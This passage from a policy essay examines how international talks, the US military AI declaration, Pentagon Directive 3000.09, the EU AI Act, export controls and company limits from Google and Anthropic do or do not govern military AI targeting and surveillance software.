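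The remaining option is to let general principles for military AI cover decision support. This is flexible, but the advice would probably be too general to help an officer who has a list of names and a few minutes to check it.

Blanchard and Bruun think there are good enough reasons for any of the three, but recommend that states consider a dedicated process. A new process seems the best fit for software that only reports, because much of the harm it can do happens outside the moment of attack. Adding this software to the Geneva talks would also let the United States or Russia block any rule.

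The United Nations has taken some steps towards a wider process. In November 2025 a committee of the General Assembly approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and Russia could not block it, because the Assembly decides by majority. The resolution led to three days of informal talks in June 2026, which covered AI for targeting and military decisions. The United States did not attend, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) calls the UN process an important development, because earlier talks had mostly covered autonomous weapons, a narrow part of military AI. Most of the states present wanted a new process open to every country, according to Just Security.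 Majority voting makes it easier to start such a process without the major military powers, but does not oblige them to follow the results.

### Promises that cover everything

Governments have made some promises about decision support, but none is binding. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Its definition of military AI explicitly includes decision support systems and software that collects and combines intelligence. The countries that endorsed it agreed that they should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and guard against automation bias. They also agreed that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, whether or not these involve weapons.

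If the United States had applied this well at Minab, someone might have acted on the warnings about old data. But no one outside a government can make it follow the declaration, and a country can stop following it without formally withdrawing.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The text agreed in Spain affirmed human oversight and called for risk assessments and thorough testing. Fewer than half of the countries represented signed it, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The United States and China did not. The article's explanation is that governments fear restraining themselves while their rivals carry on. That fear seems as strong for reconnaissance as for weapons, since an army that finds its enemy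 first has a large advantage even if people do all the firing.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

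The directive also covers *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. They may find, track and rank possible targets and suggest when to fire, and they generally don't need the senior review.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a drone that finds trucks and sends their coordinates to a nearby artillery unit. If the army adds a missile that the drone can fire only at a truck the operator has selected, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. If the drone can select the truck itself, it is an autonomous weapon and would normally need the review. The same truck detector, with the same errors, could be used in all three cases.

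This is a reasonable way to control machines that fire by themselves, but it leaves the Maven Smart System to other policies because Maven has no weapon of its own. The 2023 version appears to remain in force, and in 2026 Tan was still arguing against overhauling its definitions. It is a policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much stricter about software that only reports, but it exempts AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever does the work. A company that sells the same face-search software to an army and a police force must follow the Act for the police version.

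Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions that include searching for missing people, preventing a terrorist attack and finding suspects in serious crimes. It also bans companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. This software can't arrest anyone, but European lawmakers restricted it because identifying everyone who walks through a square is harmful in itself. Research on chilling effects follows the same reasoning.

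The Act also bars police who search recorded video for a face from making a decision that legally harms someone based on the match alone. For many uses of face recognition, at least two qualified people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. The first rule looks more useful, because having two people compare the same faces is no substitute for independent evidence.

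These rules are part of the Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

Viveros Álvarez points out that the limits on identifying people by their faces or bodies have no counterpart in armed conflict, because governments wrote the Geneva Conventions in 1949 without biometric data in mind. She argues that human rights law still applies in wartime and should help fill the gap. The military exemption is hard to justify on the basis of risk to the people identified, because an army's wrong match may get a man killed along with his family, whereas a police error may put him in jail for months. The usual justification is that EU countries have kept defence and national security under their own control. National laws could therefore contain stricter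 rules, but the Act doesn't require them to.

### Export controls

Export controls have long treated sensing as sensitive. Governments require licences for many thermal cameras, for example, though a camera can't hurt anyone.

In January 2020 the US Commerce Department applied the same idea to AI. It began requiring a licence to export certain software for analysing satellite and aerial images to any country except Canada. The rule was narrow. It covered software for training a neural network only if the software did all of the following:

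- let users mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, in the images
- adjusted those examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation
- trained the network on them
- used the trained network to find matching objects in other images

A program that found trucks just as well by a somewhat different method did not need a licence under this rule. The rule was also temporary. The Commerce Department issued it under a category of controls that last one year unless officials extend them, and officials extended this one twice, to January 2023. They could keep it after that only if they found that national security or foreign policy required it, so it has probably lapsed. The rule is evidence that a government once considered such software dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that anything restricts the software now.

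The EU's regulation on dual-use exports, in force since September 2021, bases its controls more on the buyer. It covers *cyber-surveillance items*, which are products specially designed to watch people covertly by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Some, such as equipment for intercepting mobile phones, are on a list and always need a licence. An unlisted item needs one if the authorities tell the exporter that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must tell the authorities. In guidelines from 2024, the Commission said that face recognition software for analysing stored video could be covered.

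This is one of the few rules here that deal with misuse directly, because the outcome depends on who wants the software and why. But it relies heavily on exporters being willing to investigate profitable customers. The word "covertly" may also exclude a camera network that a government boasts about, even though the network may be meant to frighten people. And licensing can do little to control a model that anyone can download, such as the open-weight Kimi K3.

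### Google's principles and Anthropic's limits

Companies have also set their own limits. In June 2018, after protests over its work on Project Maven, Google published principles that ruled out several uses of its AI, including weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

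The first limit may not have excluded Maven. Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to label video, and its employees could have replied that the labels were there to help the military attack people. The limit on surveillance avoided this problem because it applied whether or not an attack followed, but Google never precisely defined the norms that limit referred to.

In February 2025 Google dropped both limits. It now promises human oversight and due diligence, and says it aims to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, cited global competition in AI and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security.

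Anthropic's two limits for the American military divide in much the same way, between acting and only watching. They rule out using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

The first limit did not stop the military from using Claude with the Maven Smart System in Iran, because officers approved the strikes. In a February 2026 statement explaining the second limit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and contacts without a warrant, and that AI can now combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anybody's life. The limit does not cover people in other countries, although the same argument applies to them. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

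### Does a human approver make the difference?

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (April 2026), Rosa Villar, who researches the law of AI targeting, criticises the limit on autonomous weapons for implying that human authorisation is the central safeguard. Villar argues that approval means little if the approver lacks the information to judge whether an attack is lawful. Someone may look like a fighter in the data, but whether an army may attack them can depend on what they are doing at the time. If software has already turned phone records and images into a finished target, the officer sees the conclusion but not the circumstances needed to judge it. The officer's approval then leads the public to believe that somebody took care, which Villar calls an illusion of legitimacy.

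Villar does not object to systems that only present what they have gathered, because the officer remains free to work out who may be a lawful target. Villar's objection is to systems that generate the target themselves. This suggests that restrictions could begin when a system nominates a target instead of when it fires. Such rules would restrict Lavender but not a system that only labels video.

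The line would be hard to draw in practice, because a program that ranks vehicles by how suspicious they look comes close to nominating the top one as a target. Villar also goes too far in claiming that someone who approves machine-made targets can't obtain the context. An army can choose to give its officers the raw intelligence and half an hour to read it. The claim that armies turned to decision support to seem legitimate isn't well supported either, since Maven's record suggests that they mainly wanted speed. But Villar is right that a 20-second check would satisfy a rule requiring only a person's approval, and Villar's distinction explains better than Anthropic's limit does why such a check is worth so little.

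### The government's case against company limits

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put language permitting "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic would not give up its two limits, so the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in military work.

Part of the government's case is that elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI because, unlike software companies, they answer to voters and courts for how they defend the country. If every supplier could forbid the uses it disliked, the military would have to check its plans against each supplier's rules, which might change at any time. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, since a supplier might alter a model that troops depend on.

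The argument about democracy is serious, but "any lawful use" is a weak limit when so few laws apply. Claude's work with Maven is not covered by any treaty on autonomous weapons or by the Pentagon's directive. Amodei's complaint about purchased data was that the practice is legal. The argument about influence would also apply to other suppliers that update their own models, including those that accept every lawful use. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have ended the contract without labelling the company a risk.

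The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation 2–1, with the majority accepting the argument about influence. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

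Whatever the courts finally decide, a company's limit applies only to its own products. The Pentagon and the banned consultant in Mali both had other models available. A refusal can still delay the customer or leave it with a worse product. The protection for the people being watched lasts longer if other suppliers also refuse, or if a law requires them to.
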